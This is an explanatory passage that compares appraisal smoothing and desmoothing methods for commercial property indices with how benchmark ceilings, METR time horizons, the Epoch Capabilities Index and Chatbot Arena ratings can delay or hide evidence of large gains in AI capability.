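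*Private Commercial Real Estate Returns and the Valuation Process* (Alcock, Lizieri and colleagues, 2012) applied these methods to British quarterly data from the end of 1986 to 2008. The standard method gave an α of 0.06. Dividing by so small a number inflated the quarterly standard deviation of the recovered returns to 34%, against 3.25% for the index. Alcock and colleagues call this implausible. With two regimes for the market and a constant α, the standard deviation was 4.8%, and when α could also change, it was 7.95%.

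So the standard method gave far too much volatility here, although according to the mathematical result it should give too little. Both can be true because the result applies when an analyst describes the market wrongly, whereas the 34% came mainly from a very low estimate of α. In practice, the method can overstate or understate volatility.

The choice of method mattered most in the financial crisis. The index showed property values falling by less than 20% in the second half of 2008. The model with regimes for both the market and the valuers estimated the fall at 45%, and a conventional correction put it at 60%. All three figures show a sharp fall, but an investor with large debts might survive only the smallest loss.

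Economists disagree about what happens to α in a crash. In the British model, it was 0.28 in normal times and only 0.04 in quarters when share prices fell by more than about 13%. Delfim and Hoesli fitted the same kind of model to American data and found nearly the same threshold, but α rose from 0.13 to 0.55 when shares crashed. Both results are plausible because a downturn can push α in either direction. There were also very few crash quarters. In the British model, they made up about 7% of the period, or around six quarters.

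Valuers may also have changed their habits. Alcock and colleagues find some evidence that British valuers cut their figures more readily in 2007 and 2008 than in the downturn of the early 1990s, when the monthly index fell continuously from October 1989 until May 1993. An α estimated from one crash may therefore be wrong for the next.

Delfim and Hoesli apply a second filter after desmoothing to handle extreme results. The filter keeps a moving estimate of the average return and typical volatility, and pulls each recovered return towards the average depending on how unusual it is. A return 2.5 standard deviations above the average keeps about 56% of its weight. The filter replaces returns more than 5 standard deviations above the average, or more than 6.25 below, with the average itself.

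Filtering works well by most statistical measures. Before filtering, the standard and regime-switching corrections both gave quarterly standard deviations above 8%, nearly twice the sales index's 4.3%. Filtering reduced them to 5.1% and 4.5%. It also removed all the values that Delfim and Hoesli classed as outliers, which had made up 6.5% and 8% of the two series.

However, this filter could hide a sudden change from someone trying to detect one. In the last quarter of 2008, it gave the standard method's estimate a weight of about zero and replaced it with a value near the recent average. The original estimate was too extreme, but property values were falling, and the filter removed most of the evidence of the fall. Delfim and Hoesli also run the moving estimates forwards and backwards through the data and average the two, which avoids a lag but requires later returns that an analyst at the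 time would not have had.

Their results also give reason for caution about timing. Desmoothing brought the appraisal index's overall volatility closer to that of the sales index, but didn't make the individual quarters match any better. The corrected series had correlations of between 0.3 and 0.4 with the sales index in the same quarter, compared with 0.5 for the uncorrected appraisal index. Noise in the sales index lowers all these correlations, including that of the uncorrected index, so it doesn't explain why the corrected series did worse.

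### Using sales and share prices instead

If there are enough sales, an analyst can avoid desmoothing by building an index from sale prices. But different buildings sell in each period, and *A method for combining transaction- and valuation-based data* (Netzell, 2010) reviews the usual ways to adjust for this. A repeat-sales index compares the prices of the same building at two dates, so it leaves out buildings that have sold only once. A hedonic index uses regression to estimate what buyers pay for characteristics such as size, age and location, then tracks the price of a building with fixed characteristics. Index builders can also adjust for differences between buildings by using earlier appraisals, since these already account for most of them.

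These indices are noisy when sales are scarce. Ishaak, Ouwehand and Remoy describe this problem for commercial property generally in *Constructing Limited-Revisable and Stable CPPIs for Small Domains*. The indices can also disagree with each other. Delfim and Hoesli compared two American sales indices that both cover buildings from the main appraisal index. One is hedonic, and the other compares sale prices with earlier appraisals. Their quarterly standard deviations were 3.5% and 7.2% from 1984 to early 1997, but nearly equal, at 5.4% and 5.5%, from then until 2010. An analyst who tested a desmoothing method against the early data could have found it too strong or too weak, depending on which sales index they took as the true values.

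Netzell's own method combines the two kinds of data. It starts from a sales index that is noisy but up to date and an appraisal index that is smoothed but has little noise. The analyst runs a regression that predicts the sales index P from the current and previous values of the appraisal index V:

P(t) = b₀ + b₁V(t) + b₂V(t − 1) + error

If the partial-adjustment rule holds, b₁ should be 1/α and b₂ should be −(1 − α)/α. With α = 0.4 these are 2.5 and −1.5, as in the reverse filter. The regression therefore estimates α from the data, and its predicted values estimate the true index. Sales noise affects the estimated coefficients but doesn't enter the predictions directly, because the appraisals are their only inputs.

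In simulations, the predictions followed the true index closely with only 25 periods of data, even though the errors in the sales index were typically twice as large as the market's movements. The method also worked when the market had momentum, because it requires no assumption about how true values move.

The regression did less well when α changed. Netzell ran a simulation in which α was 0.4 for the first 13 periods and 0.2 for the last 12. The regression estimated α as 0.3 throughout, so it exaggerated the market's movements in the first half and understated them in the second. Netzell suggests handling such changes by re-estimating α over a moving window, though a shorter window leaves fewer data points for each estimate. A little noise in the appraisals did little harm, but with a lot of noise the predictions began to follow the appraisal index instead of the true one, and the lag returned.

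Share prices offer an earlier signal. Geltner (1997) argues in *The use of appraisals in portfolio valuation and index construction* that appraisers could be more accurate if they made more use of the prices of listed property companies. Among the variables that Alcock and colleagues tested as signals of a change in regime, returns on the wider British stock market picked up both major property downturns and some smaller ones, whereas economic growth took several quarters to react.

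Share prices need adjusting for debt before they can be compared with property values, because most listed companies borrow and debt magnifies changes in the value of their shares. If a company has financed half its buildings with debt, a 10% fall in the value of the buildings cuts the shareholders' stake by 20%. Delfim and Hoesli used the companies' accounts to remove this effect. The adjusted returns were about as volatile as those of the sales index, but the correlation between the two in the same quarter was only 0.19.

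We would expect a low correlation within the same quarter if property shares move first, so it doesn't rule them out as a warning. But the correlation would also be low if share prices mostly reflected other things, and Netzell cites evidence that they move partly independently of the property market. A fall in property shares is a good reason to look for fresh evidence about building values, but it isn't enough to determine how far those values have fallen.

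### How far the answers differ

Key and Marcato made the most direct comparison of desmoothing methods, applying five of them to the British annual index over four periods. They also varied how much correlation should remain in the corrected returns. They used a target of zero, a target of 0.25 to allow for the delays and costs of trading property, and no target, in which case they took the correction from the index's own correlations. The table gives the results for the simplest method, the reverse filter with a single constant α.

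| Period | Standard deviation of index returns | Corrected, no remaining correlation | Corrected, 0.25 remaining | Corrected, no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–2005 | 9.4% | 13.6% | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| 1971–2005 | 10.3% | 15.3% | 10.7% | 13.8% |
| 1981–2005 | 8.4% | 21.1% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| 1991–2005 | 7.0% | 8.5% | 7.1% | 8.5% |

With the same formula and target, the corrected volatility ranged from 8.5% to 21.1% depending on the starting year. Across all five methods, the results ranged from less than the index's own volatility to nearly three times it. The highest figures came from the strongest corrections over 1981 to 2005, a period dominated by the boom and crash of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

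Key and Marcato settled on a volatility of 13% to 15%, which is 1.3 to 1.5 times that of the index. They preferred the simplest method because the more elaborate ones needed more judgement and were more likely to give extreme results. They also preferred data from 1971 onwards, which avoid breaks in the older records and reduce the influence of any single cycle.

Some outside evidence supported this range of 13% to 15%. An early British index of sale prices had a volatility of 12.5%, and property shares suggested about 15% after an adjustment for debt. The range also puts property's volatility between that of government bonds and shares, as financial theory would predict. That argument is weaker, because the index was corrected partly to produce a more believable ranking.

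Practitioners gave similar figures. Key and Marcato interviewed 13 leading fund managers, advisers and forecasters, and the 11 who had an estimate of past volatility put it at 13.8% on average. Only one estimate was outside 13% to 15%. These figures are not fully independent support, because most of the firms that made their own estimates used the same simple filter on the same market.

Later studies have not produced more stable results. Gohs, Frömel and Sebastian (2022), in *Unstable Unsmoothing*, tested correction methods on more than 40 years of index data and found that the properties of the corrected returns changed markedly with the time window. Gohs (2025), in *The Choice of Unsmoothing Coefficients for Real Estate Appreciation Indices*, concludes that analysts can hardly hope to recover past market values, because several sources of error overlap and change over time. Trying more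 methods doesn't help much, since many of them use some form of Blundell and Ward's formula and so share its weaknesses.

Gohs recommends that analysts report a plausible range instead of a single corrected figure. Haurin's American figures, for example, imply an α of 0.2 by one measure and about 0.45 by another. With these values, the variance formula gives a true volatility of 15.6% or 7.5%, and both of Haurin's sales-based estimates fall within that range. Even the lower end is well above the 5.2% measured from appraisals.

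## How benchmark ceilings and combined indices hide large gains

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so it may never reflect all of a gain in capability. It differs in this from an appraisal index that follows the partial-adjustment rule, which eventually reflects all of a change in value, so analysts can recover the change by running the rule backwards.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the link between capability and score with an S-shaped curve:

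score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope a is high when the tasks are about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

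The table uses a slope of 1, and each column is two units of capability above the one before.

| Capability minus difficulty | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Points gained | | 10 | 38 | 38 | 10 | 1.6 |

A two-unit gain in capability from the midpoint adds 38 points, bringing the score to 88%, and the next two units add only 10. A four-unit jump from 88% adds only 12 points, so someone comparing scores would think it much smaller than the ordinary two-unit gain before it. Many real benchmarks flatten out even sooner because errors in the questions or answer key keep the best possible score below 100%.

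An analyst can also use this curve to estimate capability from a score, since C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ a. But the calculation magnifies score errors near 0% and 100%. If a score of 50% is one point too high, the capability estimate is off by 0.04 units, while the same error at 98% shifts it by about half a unit or more. At 100%, the formula gives no finite estimate.

The curve is just as flat at the bottom. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. A floor does less lasting damage than a ceiling, because as models improve they reach the steep part of the same test, and their scores then reflect all the progress so far, including what the test missed earlier. That progress shows up late and looks sudden. In the table, the step from −4 to −2 adds 10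 points and the equal step from −2 to 0 adds 38, which could be mistaken for a jump.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR avoids the narrow range of an ordinary benchmark by using tasks that take humans from under a minute to about 30 hours. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to complete the tasks that it solves with a stated probability, usually 50%.

METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes an average of the successful times. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, there are typically about four human attempts per task, and for 29% of tasks METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's value instead. The model then tries each task six times. For each model, METR fits the curve

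probability of success = σ(b(log h − log t))

where t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is the slope. This is the S-curve again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the capability.

A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, or that it has an even chance on each of those tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear success criteria. METR compares the human times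 to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since an employee who already knew the project would be faster.

### What happens at the end of the task suite

To locate the 50% point well, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. METR has few tasks that the strongest models usually fail.

Suppose a model solves 60% of the longest tasks, which take people 16 hours, and its success rate falls with task length at a typical pace (for example, a slope of 0.6 for each doubling). The fitted curve then crosses 50% at about 26 hours. If the model had solved 70% or 80% of those tasks, the crossing would be at 43 or 79 hours. With only a couple of dozen very long tasks, two or three extra successes would move the estimate from one figure to the next, and there are hardly any tasks near the crossing to check it against.

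In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the task suite was nearly saturated. It had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times above 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the suite had plenty of shorter tasks to rule out a low horizon but very few tasks long enough to rule out a high one.

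The estimate also depends on how the model does on easy tasks, and doing better on them sometimes lowers it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, discusses what happens if an analyst edits the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed. Its horizon falls by about 25%. The few failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% earlier.

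In May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least" 16 hours and warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Nguyen and Fithian describe the Mythos point as the last on the chart.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues introduced the replacement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working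 week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, which is about tenfold a year, the horizon would have more than tripled in the six months between the Mythos measurement and the new suite.

A working week is about 40 hours, which is inside the interval METR gave Opus 4.6 in February. So an evaluator with only the old suite could not have ruled out that Opus 4.6 had already reached the level reported for the best models nine months later. It probably hadn't, but a jump of that size could have happened without showing clearly on the chart.

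The new figures cover only work that a program can check, and models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. The human times are less reliable for long tasks, because paying people to spend a week on each one is expensive. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the previous version of the suite, and Newsroom America describes the lengths of the newly added tasks as estimates too.

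### Joining easy and hard benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, combines benchmarks of different difficulty instead of building one very long test. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score using the method of Ho and colleagues, which fits the S-curve to all the results at once. The fit estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

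Models that have taken both easy and hard benchmarks provide the links. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| Model | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 2% | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Z | 99.8% | 88% | 6 |

Y is two units above the old benchmark's difficulty and two units below the new one's, so the new benchmark is four units harder. Z is two units above the new benchmark, which puts it at 6. On the old benchmark alone, Z led Y by 12 points, which looked smaller than Y's lead over X. On the combined scale, Z's lead over Y is twice Y's lead over X, so combining benchmarks does correct for the ceilings of individual ones.

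The repair depends on models like Y. If nobody had tested Y, the estimate for Z would depend on X's 2% on the new benchmark, because Z's score on the old one is too close to 100% to help. If the new benchmark has 50 questions, that 2% is one correct answer. With three correct answers for X, the same calculation would put Z at about 4.7 instead of 6, and with none, there would be no upper limit on Z.

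The newest models, for which evaluators most want precise scores, are often in this position. Ho and colleagues say that their most recent benchmarks have few results from models that do well, so most of the data sit on the flat bottom of the curve. They think the fit probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. The first model to do well on one could therefore get a capability score that is too high, while a model tested only on older benchmarks could get one that is too low, or at least very uncertain.

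A combined index can also hide a gain on one benchmark by averaging it with results on others. Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model, though they accept that this isn't strictly true. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. If a model gained two units on one of ten equally weighted benchmarks and nothing on the rest, its combined score would rise by 0.2. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year when Ho and colleagues wrote, so the jump would look like four or five months of normal progress. That may be fine for an index of general progress, but not for someone worried about one dangerous skill.

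### What counts as an equal step

Whether a gain counts as a jump depends on the scale used to compare it with earlier gains. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Lewis observes that if capability is proportional to the time horizon, this one version update was a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings. METR had found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, so the update amounts to five or six months of progress in two and a half. That is fast, but the confidence interval is wide enough that it may not have been a jump.

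Lewis doubts that equal steps on any scale represent equal steps in capability. Time horizons may grow exponentially even if capability rises at a steady rate, because human completion times may grow exponentially as tasks get harder for the person doing them. On the ECI, the distances between models depend on the assumed S-curve. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the data about equally well but implies different distances. Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture but can change the gap between two particular models, and a search for jumps depends on such gaps.

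Nguyen and Fithian looked for a similar distortion in METR's data, using 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They estimated the relationship from the data instead, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises at a fairly constant rate elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

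A small improvement can lengthen a model's time horizon so much that it looks like a jump if difficulty barely rises with task length, and a large improvement can barely lengthen it if difficulty rises steeply. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ most from METR's for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are now old, and hardly at all for the strongest models in the data. But they warn that nobody knows whether difficulty will stay on the straight line for longer tasks. If it rises slowly between tasks that take a human a day and tasks that take a week, the latest horizons overstate recent gains, and if it rises quickly, they understate them.

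Other results are more reassuring. *BRIDGE* (2026) also estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the models' results, and found that a straight line in the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation, though this doesn't rule out a flat stretch in one part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian themselves found that their estimates of the models' underlying ability, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. So METR's chart may be a good measure of overall performance on its tasks, even if the hours on its axis are misleading in places. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) recommends reading such horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the choice of tasks and of people.

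Errors in the human completion times matter less for trends than for levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with these errors included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual testers differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. This would shift all the horizons equally on a logarithmic scale, so a jump would still be visible at full size. The check can't rule out that more skilled people did the harder tasks, which would also affect the trend.

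Lewis also suggests that a change in the tests may make progress appear to speed up. METR's suite combines a set of very short software actions with a set of longer tasks, and progress on the chart speeds up in 2024, at about the point where the best models stopped failing the short actions. The same improvement may raise scores more on longer tasks. If a task takes 20 steps and a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of finishing rises from 12% to 36%, while its score on single steps rises by only five points. Progress on the ECI also speeds up in 2024, when many new reasoning benchmarks appeared just as companies were releasing models trained to reason. Lewis therefore doubts that the two measures confirm each other, but calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would look much the same.

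### Ceilings under the three tests

In appraisal indices, successive changes are correlated, variation is low, and later readings catch up with earlier changes. A saturating benchmark can also show correlated changes and low variation, even without any appraisal-like smoothing.

If a series of models improves by exactly one unit each time, from four units below the difficulty of a benchmark with a slope of 1 to four units above it, their scores rise by 3, 7, 15, 23, 23, 15, 7 and 3 points. The correlation between one rise and the next is 0.62, although the models improve steadily and each score depends only on the current model. An economist who saw this correlation in an appraisal index, and assumed unpredictable returns, would conclude that valuers had an α of 0.38. With that α, the reverse filter turns the last gain of 3 points into a loss of 4. It treats the shrinking gains as the delayed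 effect of an earlier change, but the newest model improved as much as the others.

Only the third test, catching up, distinguishes a ceiling from smoothing. A model that scores 99% on a saturated benchmark will score about 99% again next year. Later models' scores don't show how far above the ceiling it was, so no calculation on that benchmark's scores can recover the hidden part of the gain.

Replacing a saturated benchmark suite can create an apparent catch-up. Suppose capability rises by one unit per period, and evaluators have a suite that measures up to 4. In period 8, they introduce one that measures up to 12.

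| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Published reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The missing progress appears all at once, on a date that depends on when the evaluators finished their new suite. A building's recorded value jumps in the same way if it is left unchanged until the next appraisal. The partial-adjustment rule doesn't fit such a series, and a reverse filter with α = 0.4 would inflate the step of 4 in period 8 to a jump of 10. Running the models from periods 5 to 7 on the new suite is a better remedy because it assigns their gains to the right dates.

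METR did much of this when it moved to Time Horizon 1.1, an earlier revision of its suite. It expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes.

| Model | Old suite | Revised suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
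| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new estimates were higher for recent models, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, so progress looked faster in hindsight. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different mix of tasks and to random variation between runs, and most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals. If the old ceiling had been holding estimates down, the strongest model should have gained the most, but Opus 4.5 gained much less than GPT-5. A ceiling also can't explain why the estimates for GPT-4 fell, since it was nowhere near the top of the suite. The clearest benefit of adding more long tasks was precision, with the upper limit for Opus 4.5 falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

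The November 2026 suite is a better test because the old one had run out of hard tasks by then. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have horizons far above 12 and 16 hours on the longer tasks, the old suite failed to measure a large part of their gains. If their horizons stay about the same, the recent growth came from later models. Such retests are only possible while the old models remain available, and METR had to leave some out of its earlier revision because they were no longer public.

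Benchmarks are likely to be replaced late because new ones are expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost around $100,000. The paper argues that benchmarks become more expensive as models improve. In March 2026, Cotra expected that METR's evaluators might struggle to write software tasks long enough to measure the best models through the end of the year.

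A combined index may be more like an appraisal index than any single benchmark is. Evaluators replace saturated benchmarks at different times, and a new model's results arrive over weeks or months, often with the familiar benchmarks first. If a model has made a large leap, its first ECI score may be based mostly on tests where it scores near 100%, and the estimate can rise each time a result on a harder benchmark comes in. This resembles the index in which valuers reappraise a quarter of the buildings each quarter. The fitting procedure may add slightly to the effect because it mildly penalizes extreme values, especially affecting models with few informative scores, though Lewis thinks this penalty is probably too weak to matter much.

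To test whether the ECI catches up in this way, an analyst would need each model's score as Epoch AI first published it, along with every later revision. The current scores aren't enough, because each new fit can change the estimates for old models. The analyst would also have to remove the effect of any change in scale before comparing scores. Lewis notes that GPT-5's score went from about 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch AI had chosen different units. If the adjusted scores of models that made large leaps tended to rise in the months after they were first published, while those of ordinary models did not, the index would have the kind of delay that economists find in appraisals.

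## Human ratings, human trials and published studies as late evidence

Human ratings that compare two answers have no maximum score, so they might seem to avoid the ceilings that limit benchmarks. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website later known as LMArena. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that presented the site, described a dataset of 100,000 votes. By August 2024, the public log had grown to 1.8 million.

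### From votes to ratings

The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single number. On the usual scale,

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

where R is a model's rating. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a gap of 100 points gives the higher model a 64% chance, as *RSI Arena* (2026) notes for its own ratings on this scale. In the other direction, a win rate of p implies a gap of 400 × log₁₀(p ÷ (1 − p)). Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, call one score per model "a strong promise", because it fixes the odds even for pairs that have never met. If A has a 64% chance against B, and B has a 64% chance against C, then A must have a 76% chance against C.

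According to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), the site calculates its ratings from a growing collection of votes, so they combine votes from different dates. It originally used online Elo scores, a system from chess that shifts a rating slightly after every result. This resembles the appraiser's rule because each new rating is mostly the old one. If the step is 4 points times the difference between the actual and expected results, a new model that starts 200 points too low gains only about one point per vote at first. Bradley–Terry avoids this delay by fitting all the votes at once, with no special weight for the last published rating.

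For a model that never changes, old votes are as informative as new ones, so pooling them reduces noise without adding lag. But some names refer to models that companies update. Suppose a company silently improves a model by 100 points after nine months of steady voting, and the site keeps the old votes under the same name. A month later, only a tenth of the votes concern the improved model, so the rating has risen by about 10 points. After another eight months, it has risen by about 50. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that 23 of the 129 names in the Arena log could refer to a changing model.

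*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the method also requires an unbiased sample of votes and a chain of matchups linking every model to every other.

### Gains that raters cannot see

Suppose a new model gives the better answer in 90% of comparisons with an old one. With perfect raters, the gap between them is 382 points. If raters can tell which answer is better in only half the pairs and guess on the rest, the new model wins 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of the votes, and the gap shrinks to 147 points. The table applies the same calculation to other win rates.

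| New model truly better in | Gap with perfect raters | Votes won if raters guess on half the pairs | Gap with these raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of pairs | 70 | 55% | 35 |
| 75% | 191 | 62.5% | 89 |
| 90% | 382 | 70% | 147 |
| 99% | 798 | 74.5% | 186 |

Guessing hides a larger share of a large gain than of a small one. The gap measured from these raters' votes is half the true gap in the first row and less than a quarter of it in the last. Because of the guessing, the new model can't win more than 75% of the votes however good it is, so the measured gap can't exceed 191 points. Collecting more votes from the same raters won't raise that limit.

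A rater who can't tell the answers apart may vote for a tie instead of guessing. According to Bakshi and colleagues, Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. The new model then gets 70%, the same as if those raters had guessed. Dropping the ties would give it 90% of the remaining votes and show the full gap. Ties made up 18.7% of the votes in the log, and "both are bad" another 17%. Raters may also go by appearance when they can't judge the content. People prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, and *RSI Arena* reports that Arena's default ranking has adjusted for style since May 2025.

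Using one rating per model can also hide part of the improvement from one version to the next. Based on the ratings, yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating its close relative yi-large, but it won 65% of the 229 votes between them that had a winner, which corresponds to a gap of 108 rating points instead of 35. Across all pairs of versions, Bakshi and colleagues found that votes were as one-sided as if the rating gap were 37% larger, or 19% larger when ties count as half wins. They attribute this to near-copies sharing most of their strengths and weaknesses, so that voters compare them on the few details that differ. An evaluator who uses leaderboard ratings to measure the improvement between two versions will therefore tend to underestimate it, though correcting for the effect barely changes the order of the models.

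A real jump may be easier to see than the example with constant guessing suggests, because large differences in quality are more obvious. Raters can tell a program that runs from one that crashes. But a rater who can't check mathematical proofs won't favor a correct proof over a flawed one that looks equally right.

### Experts as graders

Experts can catch differences that the public misses. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals in 44 occupations compare work by AI models with work by a human expert, without being told which was which. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

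Two graders agreed 71% of the time. If one piece of work is always better, ties are impossible and graders make independent mistakes, this implies that each grader picks the better work about 82% of the time. A model that is truly better in 90% of comparisons would then win 76% of the votes, and the 382-point gap would shrink by almost half, to about 200, which is less compression than in the first example. However, some of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste rather than mistakes.

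Expert grading is also slow. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The supply of suitable graders may shrink as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that judgement good enough to tell the best models apart is scarce and becomes more expensive as the models advance. Their labour data come from one vendor, micro1, so the data may not represent the wider market.

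Letting a model do the grading removes much of the delay. An automated grader built for GDPval agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge AI work on GDPval tasks. But a cheap model may miss improvements in much stronger ones, so scores could again level off while capability keeps rising.

### Standards that rise with the models

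When people judge whether an answer is good enough, instead of which of two is better, their standard can change over time. Chen and colleagues studied this in 1.26 million Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, between models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. It rose in all 14 pairs that people had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

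The evidence is mostly against new voters or harder prompts as the explanation. The same voter, identified by network address, became harsher by 1.9 points a month. Adjusting for the prompt's language, its difficulty and whether it involved code or mathematics lowered the main estimate only to 1.63. The log doesn't include the prompts themselves, so subtler changes in what people asked could still have played a part.

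The models on the site improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all models barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%. Someone who tracked AI by the share of answers people found acceptable would have seen no progress.

With appraisal smoothing, an index shows a jump late, whereas with this error, the rating shows the jump at once and then loses it. Suppose capability jumps by 40 points, and in each later period the raters' standard closes 40% of the remaining distance to the new level. The rating first rises by the full 40 points, then falls to 24 and then 14 points above its old level as the raters get used to better answers. A reverse filter would exaggerate both the rise and the fall.

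Relative votes were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Chen and colleagues also found a way to correct the absolute votes. For each model, they used pairs of other models to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted that change. This cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, so regularly asking people to judge a few unchanged models can show how much voters' standards have changed.

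### Looking for anchoring

The closest parallel to a cautious valuer would be an expert who judges a new model partly by what earlier models could do. There is little direct evidence that experts do this. Chen and colleagues explain that most data on how people judge AI come from a single moment, from systems that were changing, or from people who knew which system they were using. Their own result points instead to a rising standard, which lowers the rating of an old model but doesn't hold back the rating of a new one. They also found that seeing a stronger model in one comparison didn't make people harsher in the next.

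Blind comparisons leave little room for anchoring, since the rater isn't supposed to know which model produced the work. But the blinding in GDPval was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so a grader could have guessed the source and let a low opinion of earlier versions influence the rating.

Surveys and forecasts leave more room for old evidence to influence answers, because people have to rely on memory. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. They knew that AI had slowed developers down in an earlier METR trial, and may have relied too heavily on that result, much as a valuer may rely too heavily on the last appraisal. METR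 weakly favours another explanation, that knowing about the trial made its staff more realistic.

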